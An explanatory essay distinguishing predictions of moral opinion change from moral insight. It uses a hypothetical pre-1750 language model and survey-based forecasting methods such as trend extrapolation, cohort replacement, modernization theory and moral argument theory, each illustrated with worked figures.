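# Predicting moral opinion change versus discovering moral truth

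## Two different questions about a moral change

Moral opinion, meaning what people in a population say is right or wrong, changes over time. Many empires once protected slavery by law, but it now has almost no public defenders. Observers can predict some of these changes from patterns, much as demographers can predict a falling birth rate. Finding out what is actually right or wrong seems to be a different task, one for moral reasoning. But both tasks can produce the same statement, and then it takes care to tell which one someone has done.

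Suppose engineers train a language model only on texts from before 1750, then ask it about the future of slavery. The model answers that governments will abolish slavery within 150 years. That is roughly true. Britain passed an act abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833, and the United States abolished it in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, though it lasted well past 1900 in some other places. How might the model have reached its answer?

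- It continued a trend. Serfdom had been receding in western Europe for centuries, and a system that treated slavery as more of the same would project its end. It would have had to pick the right trend, since the number of Africans whom traders shipped across the Atlantic was still rising in 1750.
- It copied a minority's prophecy. The Quaker Benjamin Lay published a book against slaveholders in Philadelphia in 1737, and a tract by someone like him might well promise that God would put an end to the practice.
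- It registered which arguments spread. Appeals to cruelty and liberty may have been winning converts faster than the replies to them, whatever the merits of either.
- It worked out from the reasons available in its texts that slavery is wrong, and expected other people to work it out too.

Only working out that slavery is wrong involves moral discovery. Even then, a prediction about the year 1900 depends on the assumption that people tend to notice such wrongs and act on them.

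The cut-off date matters a good deal in this example because a present-day model that condemns slavery may be repeating the condemnations in its training text. For that reason, the forum post *Convergence of human and AI values* calls the ethical reasoning of current models very weak evidence of discovery. Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1750 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out.

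The training text itself has to end at an early date. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans calls models trained this way "vintage" and imagines cut-offs as early as AD 200. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on no text later than 1930, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares a handful of historical models with cut-offs between 1875 and 1930. The bibliography of *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a Classical Chinese model, lists another model whose name suggests an earlier period, the Ming dynasty, which fell in 1644. *ProgressGym* (2024) offers a model for every century from the 13th to the 21st, but its developers made them by further training modern Llama 3 models on old texts, so they may well retain later knowledge.

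A model trained on text up to 1750 would probably accept slavery, as most of its sources did. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, warns that such models reproduce the prejudices of the period along with its language. Given the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock hostile figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral newspaper opening, produced a birth notice. These are single samples, and the hostile one came from a phrase that invited it, but they suggest why an answer that contradicts the prevailing view in the texts would be interesting. Such an answer could still be a poor forecast. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model, talkie, gave answers that cast doubt on a second world war and described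 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.

### Forecast, verdict and insight

An opinion forecast is a claim about what people will later think is right or wrong. For example, "By 1900 most Europeans will think slavery is wrong" comes true if most Europeans think so in 1900, whether or not they have good reasons.

A moral verdict is a person's or model's own claim that something is right or wrong. "Slavery is wrong" is a verdict. "Quakers think slavery is wrong" is a report about Quakers, and someone who approves of slavery can make that report without contradiction.

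Moral insight means reaching a correct or better-justified moral verdict because of the reasons that support it. A man who condemns slavery because a coin landed heads has the right verdict but no insight. Someone who condemns it only because her teacher did may be better placed than he is, but any insight was the teacher's. How strictly to interpret "because of the reasons" is a separate, hard question.

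Strictly speaking, the 1750 model's answer was about law. It becomes an opinion forecast only if we assume that governments abolish slavery once enough people oppose it, and that assumption is shaky. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry, Tam and Meek Lange (2024) cite the philosopher Anthony Appiah's argument that people widely believed the slave trade to be immoral long before Britain ended it. A forecaster could therefore predict the change in opinion correctly and still be wrong by decades about when the law would change.

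The experiment by Yakura and colleagues illustrates the difference between predicting a moral judgment and making one. Each of the 240 participants interacted with either talkie or a current model and had to guess whether it would evaluate a morally contested situation as good, bad or neither. A participant could guess every answer correctly while disagreeing with all of them, so a high score would not show that the participant had learned what is good.

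### Four combinations

Since a forecast and a verdict are about different things, either can be right while the other is wrong. The economist and philosopher Adam Smith reached the right verdict on slavery but made the wrong forecast. According to *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett, 2025), Smith considered slavery deeply immoral, a complete violation of a person's natural rights. He also thought it was bad economics, because the work of free people costs less in the end. Yet in his *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, from 1762, he held that slavery had "hardly any possibility of being abolished".

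Smith had plausible reasons for his prediction. Slaves made up most of a West Indian planter's wealth, and he expected planters to revolt before they accepted abolition. He also thought people enjoy giving orders to inferiors more than bargaining with them. Parliament passed the abolition act 71 years after his prediction. Smith was predicting the fate of the institution more than public opinion, but his prediction rested partly on the view that slaveholders would never change their minds.

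For the reverse combination, imagine an official in a country with a small religious minority. From newspapers, sermons and the rumours that catch on, he concludes that within ten years most of his neighbours will think it right to drive the minority out. Ten years later they do think so, and he is pleased, because he thought it right all along. He was excellent at forecasting their opinion, but that skill did nothing to improve his own moral judgement, which was terrible.

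A person can also get both questions wrong. Alexander Stephens, vice president of the Confederacy, told an audience in 1861 that the new government was founded on the truth of racial inequality. He was confident of "the ultimate universal acknowledgment of the truths upon which our system rests".

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Right forecast** | An abolitionist of 1750 who condemns slavery and expects most people to condemn it by 1900 | The official who foresees that his neighbours will favour a persecution, and approves of it |
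| **Wrong forecast** | Adam Smith, who condemned slavery and saw hardly any chance of its abolition | Alexander Stephens, who defended slavery and expected the world to agree with him |

The table shows that one achievement can occur without the other, but not how often this happens. People with good moral judgement might still be better or worse forecasters on average.

### Why the two are easy to confuse

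For a given practice, let *v* be the correct verdict, *o* the opinion most people will hold at a later date, *f* the forecast of that opinion, and *m* the verdict the person or model gives as its own. Each can take the value "right" or "wrong". The forecast succeeds if *f* = *o*, and the person's or model's verdict succeeds if *m* = *v*.

In well-known reforms such as the abolition of slavery or votes for women, the opinion that won is also the one that readers today think correct, so for them *o* = *v*. A system with no moral ability can then get both answers right by predicting the future majority opinion and giving that prediction as its own verdict, setting *m* equal to *f*. Detecting this requires a divergent case, a question on which the forecast of opinion and the best-supported moral verdict differ. The official's persecution is a divergent case, and a list of celebrated reforms leaves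 such cases out.

A correct prediction favours moral insight over trend-following only if a system with insight was more likely to make it. If, to use invented numbers, a system that extrapolates trends and a system with real moral insight would each predict abolition 90% of the time, the prediction leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. If those who see that slavery is wrong tend to be as pessimistic as Smith, and predict abolition only 60% of the time, a correct prediction counts a little against insight, turning even odds into odds of 2 to 3 for insight.

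Hindsight makes matters worse, because people list the celebrated reforms after the fact. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that any plausible index of moral progress must include certain paradigm cases, such as the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty. He concedes that this choice may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. Present-day readers fill in *v* themselves, and they tend to use the opinion that won.

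Ordinary language also blurs the distinction. "People will come to realise that slavery is wrong" both predicts a change of opinion and asserts that slavery is wrong, because people can only realise what is true. Stephens used the same construction when he spoke of acknowledging truths. He compared his doctrine to the principles of Galileo, Adam Smith and William Harvey, which had been slow to win acceptance, and he took its eventual victory to follow from its truth. So a person can sincerely predict that others will discover a moral truth, and be wrong both about whether it is true and about whether opinion will change.

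Some philosophers have had a principled reason for treating the two questions as one. G. W. F. Hegel held that history has an inner logic, the gradual realisation of freedom. On a view like his, someone who knew where history was heading would also know a good deal about what is worth having. Few philosophers of progress accept that metaphysics today. Without it, we need some other reason to infer that a moral view is right from the fact that it will prevail.

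Willison (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could discover general relativity. If it did, nobody would need to ask what physicists later came to believe, because the equations predict how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and astronomers can measure it. A model's claim that slavery is wrong can't be tested this way, or at least not by any measurement that all sides would accept. A count of later opinions can only test the claim as a forecast of what people would come to believe.

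### What would make a verdict correct

Calling a moral verdict correct assumes that something makes it correct, and philosophers disagree about what that would be.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. For a realist, slavery was wrong in 1750 even where nobody said so, and a person who came to see that it was wrong had discovered a moral truth.

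Constructivism is the view that moral truth is what a suitable procedure of reasoning would yield if carried out properly.

Moral scepticism is the doubt that there are any moral truths, or that anyone can know them. A sceptic can still forecast opinions and score the forecasts, but doubts that the columns of the table mark a real difference, or that anyone can tell which column a person belongs in.

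Forecasting moral opinion differs from discovering moral truth even under constructivism, which ties moral truth to what people would conclude through an ideal procedure. The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers an example of such a standard, although he is a pragmatist who sees morality as a way of solving problems in living together. He asks what everyone affected by a practice would endorse in a conversation with full information and mutual sympathy. In 1750, such a conversation about slavery would have had to include the enslaved. An opinion forecast concerns what actual people will think with whatever information and sympathy they have, so it can differ from the outcome of Kitcher's conversation as easily as from a realist's moral facts.

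Realists can accept that some moral truths were out of reach in some centuries. Thomas Nagel distinguishes reasons that were accessible all along from reasons that people could grasp only after certain institutions and ideas had developed. He puts the reasons against slavery in the first group and the reasons for freedom of religion, as modern liberals understand it, in the second. He thinks no amount of good reasoning would have revealed the latter to someone living under feudalism. If Nagel is right, the 1750 model could in principle have worked out what is wrong with slavery from the texts it had, but a model with a medieval cut-off could not have worked out the case for freedom of religion.

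The forum post *A testable approach to AI value alignment* poses a related puzzle about a superintelligence built in the 1800s. Its makers align it to their own values, and it goes on to permit slavery. Is that a success or a failure? Someone who thinks there was a moral truth for the machine to find has a reason to call it a failure, and a thorough moral sceptic does not have that reason.

### Moral progress and mere change

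Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs or practices, so claims of progress are comparative. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) explains that calling equal voting rights for women progress means that things are better than they were, and leaves open how good they are now. Moral change is any shift in those beliefs or practices, whether or not it is an improvement. For example, the official's neighbours underwent a moral change when they came to favour persecution.

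One way to avoid arguing about "better" is to measure progress within a single concept. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) gives the example of the right to vote, where progress means extending the right beyond the narrow group that first held it. The blog finds this definition rather thin because it doesn't show whether the world is improving in general. The definition also makes progress easy to forecast, because the size of an electorate can be counted. But counting voters doesn't show that a wider electorate is better, so that judgement needs a separate basis.

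Musschenga and Meynen (2017) would require more than improvement for a change to count as progress. An architect who makes random changes to a house design, and by luck ends up with a better one, has not made progress in designing it. By that standard, if a population's moral opinions improved because of, say, a change in diet, that would be luck rather than progress. Others count any improvement as progress, whatever its cause. The difference matters for the abolition of slavery because historians still dispute how much moral arguments contributed to it.

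People are poor judges of the direction of moral change. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people consistently describe those around them as less kind and honest than people used to be, although repeated surveys show that people in each period have rated the morality of their own time about the same. Yakura and colleagues built their experiment around this finding, known as the illusion of moral decline.

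## How moral opinion can be forecast without moral reasoning

Past survey answers are enough for a rough forecast of moral opinion. Other forecasts use the respondents' ages, the growth of national income, or a count of the kinds of argument people use on each side. Someone with no moral views could use any of this information, and some of the resulting forecasts have been fairly good.

Much of the evidence comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults that has run since 1972. One question is whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. The share of respondents who chose "not wrong at all" rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. It then fell, which makes the series a useful test of forecasting methods as well as an easy example.

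### Trend extrapolation

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a series by continuing its past course. The simplest version uses the straight line that lies closest to the past readings, in the sense that it makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Let *t* be the year of a reading, *y* the percentage, and *t̄* and *ȳ* their averages. The slope of the line, in percentage points a year, is

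*b* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

and the forecast for a later year *T* is *ȳ* + *b*(*T* − *t̄*).

Six GSS readings are 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. The average year is 2002 and the average share is 35.7%. The least-squares slope is 1,893 / 1,670, or about 1.13 points a year. The forecast for 2024, 22 years after the average year, is 35.7 + 22 × 1.13, or about 61%.

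An even simpler rule is to predict no change, which gives 62%. Forecasters use rules like this as a baseline, a simple rule that a person or model must beat before its success needs a further explanation. (The line comes out below the last reading because acceptance had lately risen faster than its long-run average, leaving the 2021 figure almost five points above the line.)

The reported figure for 2024 was about 55%. The straight line missed by six points and "no change" missed by seven.

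Nothing in this calculation refers to sex, consent or harm, and the same arithmetic would serve for cigarette sales. It also has an obvious defect. The line reaches 100% in about 2059 and keeps going, and it puts acceptance slightly below zero in 1970. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, avoid this by working with the logarithm of the odds, logit(*y*) = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), where *y* is now a proportion between 0 and 1. They estimate a constant yearly drift *c* on that scale and add it to the latest reading:

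logit(forecast) = logit(latest reading) + *c* × (years ahead)

For the six readings above, the best-fitting drift is about 0.058 a year. Starting from 62%, that gives a forecast of 66% for 2024, which is about 11 points too high. The more sensible formula does worse here because it starts from a high reading and then adds to it.

There is reason to doubt the 2021 figure, and therefore whether the fall was real. Strimling and colleagues explain that the pandemic forced the GSS to stop interviewing people in their homes and instead invite them by post to fill in a questionnaire on the web. The response rate dropped from 60% in 2018 to 17% in 2021. If the people who replied were more liberal than average, the 62% was too high, and some of the later fall is only a correction. But the 2022 figure was 61%, so the high result was not confined to 2021.

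The polling company Gallup provides a separate check by asking Americans each May whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share who said yes rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023 and stayed there through 2025. Extending a straight line through the 2001 and 2022 figures would have given 74% for 2024, ten points too high. Gallup's levels differ from those in the GSS, as expected with a different question, but the fall is about the same size. The GSS's change of method therefore probably didn't produce the whole reversal.

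Trends can be useful for forecasting even if one forecast misses badly. In a retrospective test, Strimling and colleagues used earlier General Social Survey data to forecast 63 moral opinions for 2018. For all four starting years they tried, continuing the trend was more accurate than predicting no change. They point out that this could only happen if something had been pushing opinion steadily in one direction. The formula doesn't identify the cause, so it can't be used to predict when the trend will stop.

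### Cohort replacement

Average opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is the group of people born in a particular year or span of years.

A forecaster can estimate how fast generational replacement changes opinion by multiplying the share of adults replaced each year by the gap in opinion between those who enter the adult population and those who leave it. If 1.5% of adults are new each year, 70% of the newcomers accept some practice, and 30% of the people who die accepted it, the gap is 40 points and acceptance rises by 0.015 × 40 = 0.6 points a year, or 12 points over 20 years. The gap is invented, but the turnover is about right for the United States, where roughly four million people turn 18 each year in an adult population of about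 260 million. The forecaster can do this with population tables and survey answers sorted by age, without knowing why the young disagree with the old.

Replacement is slow, which limits how much change in opinion it can explain. Between 2000 and 2021 the GSS series on same-sex relations rose by 33 points, almost 1.6 points a year. With annual turnover of 1.5%, replacement alone could produce that rise only if the gap between newcomers and the dead were about 105 points. The largest possible gap is 100 points, so many people must have changed their minds.

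They must have done so again after 2021, in the other direction, unless the surveys reached different sorts of people. This is how acceptance changed by age:

| Age | 2021 | 2024 | If nobody had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 79% | 69% | Depends on the new 18- to 20-year-olds |
| 30–44 | 68% | 61% | Up |
| 45–64 | 61% | 51% | Up |
| 65 and over | 53% | 45% | Up |

The last column follows from how people move through the age groups. Over three years, the 30–44 group gains everyone who was 27 to 29, from a more accepting group, and loses its oldest members to a less accepting one. If people kept their opinions, this would raise acceptance in the 30–44 group, and the same applies to the 45–64 group. The over-65s gain people from a more accepting group and lose members, mainly the oldest, to death. Acceptance instead fell in all three groups.

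New arrivals alone are unlikely to explain the fall in the youngest group. Only about a quarter of the people aged 18 to 29 in 2024 had been under 18 in 2021. Acceptance among them would have to be about 39%, lower than among pensioners, to pull the group down from 79% to 69%. The samples for single age groups are small, though, so the exact figures could be off by several points.

Sociologists have a standard way of separating replacement from changed minds, which Glenn Firebaugh developed in the late 1980s. It fits the equation

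opinion = *a* + *b*₁ × (year of survey) + *b*₂ × (year of birth)

to the answers of everyone in a run of surveys. The coefficient *b*₁ estimates how fast people born in the same year shift as time passes, and *b*₂ estimates how much opinion differs from one birth year to the next. Suppose *b*₁ is 0.5 points and *b*₂ is 0.4 points, and the average birth year of respondents moves forward by 15 years over 20 years of surveys. Then changed minds account for 20 × 0.5 = 10 points of the total change and replacement for 15 × 0.4 = 6 points.

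Surveys that question different people each time can only estimate indirectly how many people change their minds. In 2020 Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used panels from the General Social Survey, in which interviewers questioned the same people three times over four years. If people revise their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If their views are settled and their answers just vary a little, the first and second answers should predict the third about equally well. They found the second pattern on most questions. Lasting changes of mind were uncommon, with gay rights among the clearer exceptions.

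Christian Today's *Liberal Britain* reports that the Policy Institute at King's College London also attributed part of Britain's liberal shift since 1989 to generational replacement, as baby boomers took the place of people born before the Second World War. If Kiley and Vaisey are right, age gaps are a decent guide to the future of many opinions but a poor guide to the fastest-changing ones.

### Wealth and modernization

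Replacement does not explain why the young differ from the old. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that people raised amid poverty and danger highly value economic security and order, while people raised in comfort take those for granted and care more about self-expression and individual rights. As countries grow richer, each generation should therefore be more tolerant than its parents. Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, put more weight on what people can do with their freedom. He argued that money and education make freedom more useful to people, so they come to value it more.

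A researcher can forecast moral opinion from income by measuring how opinion varies with income across countries, predicting future income, and finding the opinion that matches it. Suppose acceptance of divorce is ten points higher where people are twice as rich. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, so the forecast is a ten-point rise over roughly that period. Inglehart thought that people form their basic values in youth, so a careful forecaster would also add a delay while the richer generation grows up. None of these steps requires the forecaster to decide whether divorce is wrong, and someone who believes it is could make the same forecast.

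There is good evidence that economic development goes with more tolerant and trusting values. Inglehart and Wayne Baker found this pattern in a 2000 study of 65 societies. They also found that a country's religious history had a lasting effect on its values, so that historically Protestant, Orthodox and Islamic societies differed in ways that income did not explain. Two countries with the same income could therefore need quite different forecasts.

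In a more recent test, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about everyday behaviour. They rated how appropriate it is to do things such as sing, curse, kiss or eat in settings such as a library, a bus or a funeral. For 26 societies, the researchers also had ratings from 20 years earlier. They used modernization theory to predict that people would become more permissive overall, and more tolerant of vulgar behaviour in particular, but stricter about behaviour that inconveniences others. People did become more permissive overall and stricter about the most inconsiderate behaviour, but contrary to the prediction, they also became stricter about the most vulgar behaviour. More than half of the respondents in the newer survey were students, so the results may be less representative of older adults.

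Over longer periods, the link between wealth and moral outlook looks weaker. The economist Michael Jetter, whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (2025), counted the language of universal morality in 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. Its use declined markedly in each of the six languages he studied most closely, among them American English, French and German, even as the countries where people speak them became many times richer. Word counts are weak evidence of opinion, since the mix of books also changed, but they do not support a simple forecast that moral concern will keep widening.

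Modernization theory also has trouble predicting which norms will change fastest. In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues observe that its supporters have listed norms that should change in a given direction, but have not tried to explain why some change faster than others. A forecaster who knows only that Americans will be richer can't tell whether acceptance of gay relationships or of marijuana will move more. The theory has trouble with short periods too, as when American income per person rose between 2021 and 2024 while acceptance of same-sex relations fell.

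A forecaster also can't safely treat differences between people as if they were changes over time. In the 2024 GSS, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. But richer people also tend to have more education, which a pay rise for everyone would not provide. Whether wealth helps a forecaster is a separate question from how much of past moral change is due to wealth rather than education.

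### Moral argument theory

Kimmo Eriksson, Pontus Strimling and their colleagues in Sweden have tried to predict both the direction and the speed of change, issue by issue. They start from moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology that sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. Concerns about harm, fairness and liberty are "individualizing", because they focus on what happens to individuals. Concerns about loyalty, authority and purity are "binding", because they focus on the group and its order. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, make four assumptions:

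- In daily life, people come across arguments for different moral opinions.
- Nearly everyone cares about individualizing arguments, but binding arguments matter mainly to conservatives.
- People broadly agree about which kinds of argument can support which opinion, whatever they think of the opinion.
- An argument is more likely to change someone's mind if it is of a kind that person cares about.

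In the debate over gay marriage, for example, supporters usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. Liberals who hear both sides will find only the supporters' arguments relevant, so more of them will move towards support than away from it. Conservatives respond to both kinds of argument, so at first they don't move in either direction. But as liberals change sides, conservatives hear the case for gay marriage more often and begin to move towards support too.

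In this theory, an opinion has an argument advantage to the degree that it is easier than the opposite opinion to support with appeals to harm, fairness and liberty. Strimling and colleagues use a model in which *q* is the share of liberals in the population, and *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion. Its overall popularity is *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*. In each short period, a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion with probability *d*. If that opinion differs from their own, they switch to it with probability *s*, except that liberals switch away from the advantaged opinion with the smaller probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1.

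The change among liberals is the number who switch to the opinion minus the number who abandon it:

Δ*l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

For conservatives the two switching probabilities are equal, and the expression simplifies:

Δ*c* = *ds*[(1 − *c*)*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)] = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

So conservatives move only when liberals are ahead of them. Suppose half the population is liberal, both groups are evenly split, *a* is 0.4 and *d* times *s* is 0.1. In the first period, liberal support rises from 50% to 51%, and conservative support stays at 50%. In the second, conservative support rises by 0.05 percentage points, and it keeps rising as long as liberals stay ahead.

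Adding the two equations, weighted by the size of each group, gives a simple result for the whole population:

Δ*p* = *dsqa* × *l*(1 − *p*)

The advantaged opinion gains faster when the advantage *a* is larger and when there are more liberals. The right-hand side is never negative, so in this model an advantaged opinion cannot lose ground overall, and even one with a tiny advantage eventually reaches 100%. Few people would believe that of any real opinion, so the model is better read as describing the speed and direction of change over a few decades.

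### Measuring argument advantage

To make forecasts, the researchers need to know which side has the advantage on each issue, so they ask ordinary people which arguments support each side. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) recruited 568 Americans online and showed them moral questions from the GSS, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. After answering yes or no, participants chose the arguments that justified their answer from a list of stock arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly" or "someone shows a lack of respect for authority". They then chose the arguments they would expect from somebody who had given the opposite answer. About 110 people judged each of the 98 questions.

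Eriksson and colleagues count four kinds of argument as acceptable to nearly everyone: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. For each participant, the advantage of "yes" is the share of these four kinds that they think support "yes" minus the share that they think support "no". If a participant thinks that harm and fairness support "yes" and that liberty supports "no", the advantage is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The score for the question is the average over all participants and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

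People show surprisingly little tendency to tick more of the attractive arguments for their own side. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the procedure with 27 questions from another survey, the American National Election Studies, liberals' and conservatives' scores correlated at 0.92. Vartanova's group found similar agreement between men and women and among the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil, and concluded that the fit between a moral concern and an opinion can count as "an objective quality of the opinion". Here "objective" means that the answer hardly depends on who is asked. People can agree that opponents of assisted dying appeal to the sanctity of life and still disagree about whether those opponents are right.

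The scores record which kinds of argument people think fit a position, not whether the arguments are sound. If a rumour spread that members of a religious minority were poisoning wells, people who believed it, and many who didn't, would agree that "someone is physically harmed" is an argument for expelling the minority. Their answers would count the same whether or not the rumour was true, and whether or not poisoned wells would justify expelling anyone. With enough such answers, the procedure would forecast growing support for the expulsion. An argument from authority would add nothing to a position's score, even if it were true and careful.

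A researcher could think that purity matters more than fairness and still use the method successfully, since it relies on what persuades other people. The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where Strimling works, recommends argument analysis to people who study the future, including for issues with no past polls to extrapolate from. It also advises marketers to match their messages to values that are likely to become more popular.

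### Tests of the theory

The group's first large test, in 2019, compared the scores of 74 moral issues with 44 years of GSS answers. Opinions that people could defend by appeal to harm and fairness tended to gain support, and those with bigger advantages gained it faster. Stockholm University's announcement of the results contrasted gay rights, where the fairness arguments are mostly on one side and opinion moved quickly, with euthanasia and pornography, where both sides have strong arguments and opinion has changed more slowly. Nautilus quotes the researchers giving the same explanation for slow change on abortion, affirmative action and suicide.

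*Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) extended the test to 98 issues in the United States and 108 in Britain. The scores predicted trends well in both countries, and on the 27 issues polled in both, opinion had moved in very similar ways. Souza (2020) found that the scores also predicted the direction and speed of change in Brazil. These results make it less likely that the theory describes only American politics, though Britain and the United States share a language and much of their public debate.

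The widest test covers 33 questions in 94 societies. Strimling and colleagues took the answers from two international survey programmes that began in the 1980s, and registered their main analysis before collecting the argument scores from 965 people in Greece and the United States. They measured change in log odds per decade. Acceptance of homosexuality, for instance, rose by about 0.65, so the ratio of people who accept it to people who don't almost doubled in ten years.

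In one survey programme, with ten questions in the registered analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87. In the other, with 15 questions, it was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be close to zero. Across all 33 questions and all the data, it was 0.63, which means that argument advantage is associated with about 40% of the variation in opinion change (0.63 squared). The researchers entered each question twice, once for each side with the signs reversed, so the correlations also reflect how well argument advantage predicts the direction of change.

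They also scored each position on how well loyalty, authority and purity supported it. That score correlated with change at −0.65, so positions that rest on tradition and purity tended to lose ground. On many issues the side with the fairness arguments lacks the purity arguments, so the two scores carry much the same information and this result is not a wholly separate success.

It is easier to find correlations with past trends than to make good forecasts. The fairest comparison is in the 2022 paper, where Strimling and colleagues compared argument advantage with the simpler rules. They assumed that an opinion's yearly drift is *c* = *α* + *β* × (argument advantage), and estimated *α* and *β* from past GSS data. Using data up to 2018, they got *α* = 0.00 and *β* = 0.24. An opinion with 50% support and an advantage of 0.25 would then drift by 0.06 a year in log odds, reaching about 57% after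 five years. The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Period | No change | Trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2018 to 2021 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Only the bottom row is a true forecast. The researchers already had the 2018 results when they calculated the others, and participants supplied the argument scores after most of the change had happened. If people come to see a winning opinion as the fair one, scores collected late would seem to predict changes that had in fact influenced those scores. The 2021 forecast avoids this problem. In that forecast, argument advantage beat "no change" by a small but statistically reliable margin and tied with trend extrapolation. It got the direction of change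 right for 68% of 60 opinions, compared with 60% for the trend.

When the researchers left out 14 questions on race, policing and free speech for racists and militarists, the share of directions they predicted correctly rose to 76%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol may have affected answers to those questions. The researchers chose the exclusions after seeing the results, so the improvement is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

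Other studies examine whether people respond to arguments as the theory assumes. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. Individualizing arguments moved people of all political views, while binding arguments moved conservatives. In an Institute for Futures Studies article, Strimling calls this a "built-in moral tilt" in public debate. His group acknowledges that earlier experiments by other researchers had mixed results.

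Eriksson and colleagues looked for the same tilt in ordinary conversation. Liberals who often discuss politics hold more liberal moral opinions than liberals who rarely do, especially on issues where the argument advantage is large. Conservatives' opinions vary little with how often they discuss politics. This fits the theory, but it could also be that people who discuss politics often know better what their side is supposed to think. Research from outside the group supports the prediction that liberals lead and conservatives follow. In *Was There a Culture War?*, Baldassarri and Park found that both Democrats and Republicans had been adopting more progressive moral views, with Democrats moving first.

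### Exceptions and criticisms

The clearest failure concerns immigrants. Respondents thought individualizing arguments strongly favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, with an advantage of 0.47, one of the highest in the 2025 study. Yet support for equal rights fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that support fell because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the economic effects, factors their theory leaves out. That may well be true, but a forecaster would have needed to know it in advance.

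Other misses are less conspicuous. In the analysis that uses all the data, the advantage points in the direction of the actual change on 19 of the 33 questions and in the opposite direction on 11. On the other three, either the advantage or the change rounds to zero. Many of the 11 changes were small, but acceptance of parents beating their children rose even though rejecting it had a clear advantage. Most of the 19 successes concern sex, marriage, abortion or family life, and several issues appear twice because both survey programmes covered them. A crude rule that people become more permissive about sex and family would also have predicted most of the 19 correctly.

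Gallup's questions on animals show how hard the theory can be to apply to a new case. The share of Americans who find medical testing on animals acceptable fell from almost two-thirds in 2001 to a little under half in 2025, as one might expect if arguments about harm persuade people. But about six in ten accept wearing fur, much as they did in 2001, though fur is not obviously easier to defend than medical testing.

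A deeper worry is that moral argument theory assumes the appeal of each kind of argument stays constant. In an account of 20th-century moral language published by the World Economic Forum (2019), talk of harm declined from 1900 to the 1970s, apart from rises around the world wars, and then rose steeply from about 1980. Nearly all the polling that supports the theory comes from after 1972, so the theory may describe a period when arguments about harm happened to be growing more popular. If so, it would give poor forecasts for a period like the 1930s. The theory also depends on people being free to argue, so its registered analysis excluded countries with little press freedom.

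The economist Robin Hanson doubts that arguments cause moral opinion to change. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, published on Overcoming Bias, he notes that the moral arguments people cite today closely resemble ones known long ago, and he suspects that people use them to justify what they already do. The age of these arguments is a difficulty for the model, because if fairness has always been an advantage, the opinions it favours should have won centuries ago. But the forecasts could still be accurate even if Hanson is right. A falling barometer predicts rain without causing it, and similarly, some other factor might both make an opinion easy to defend and cause it to spread.

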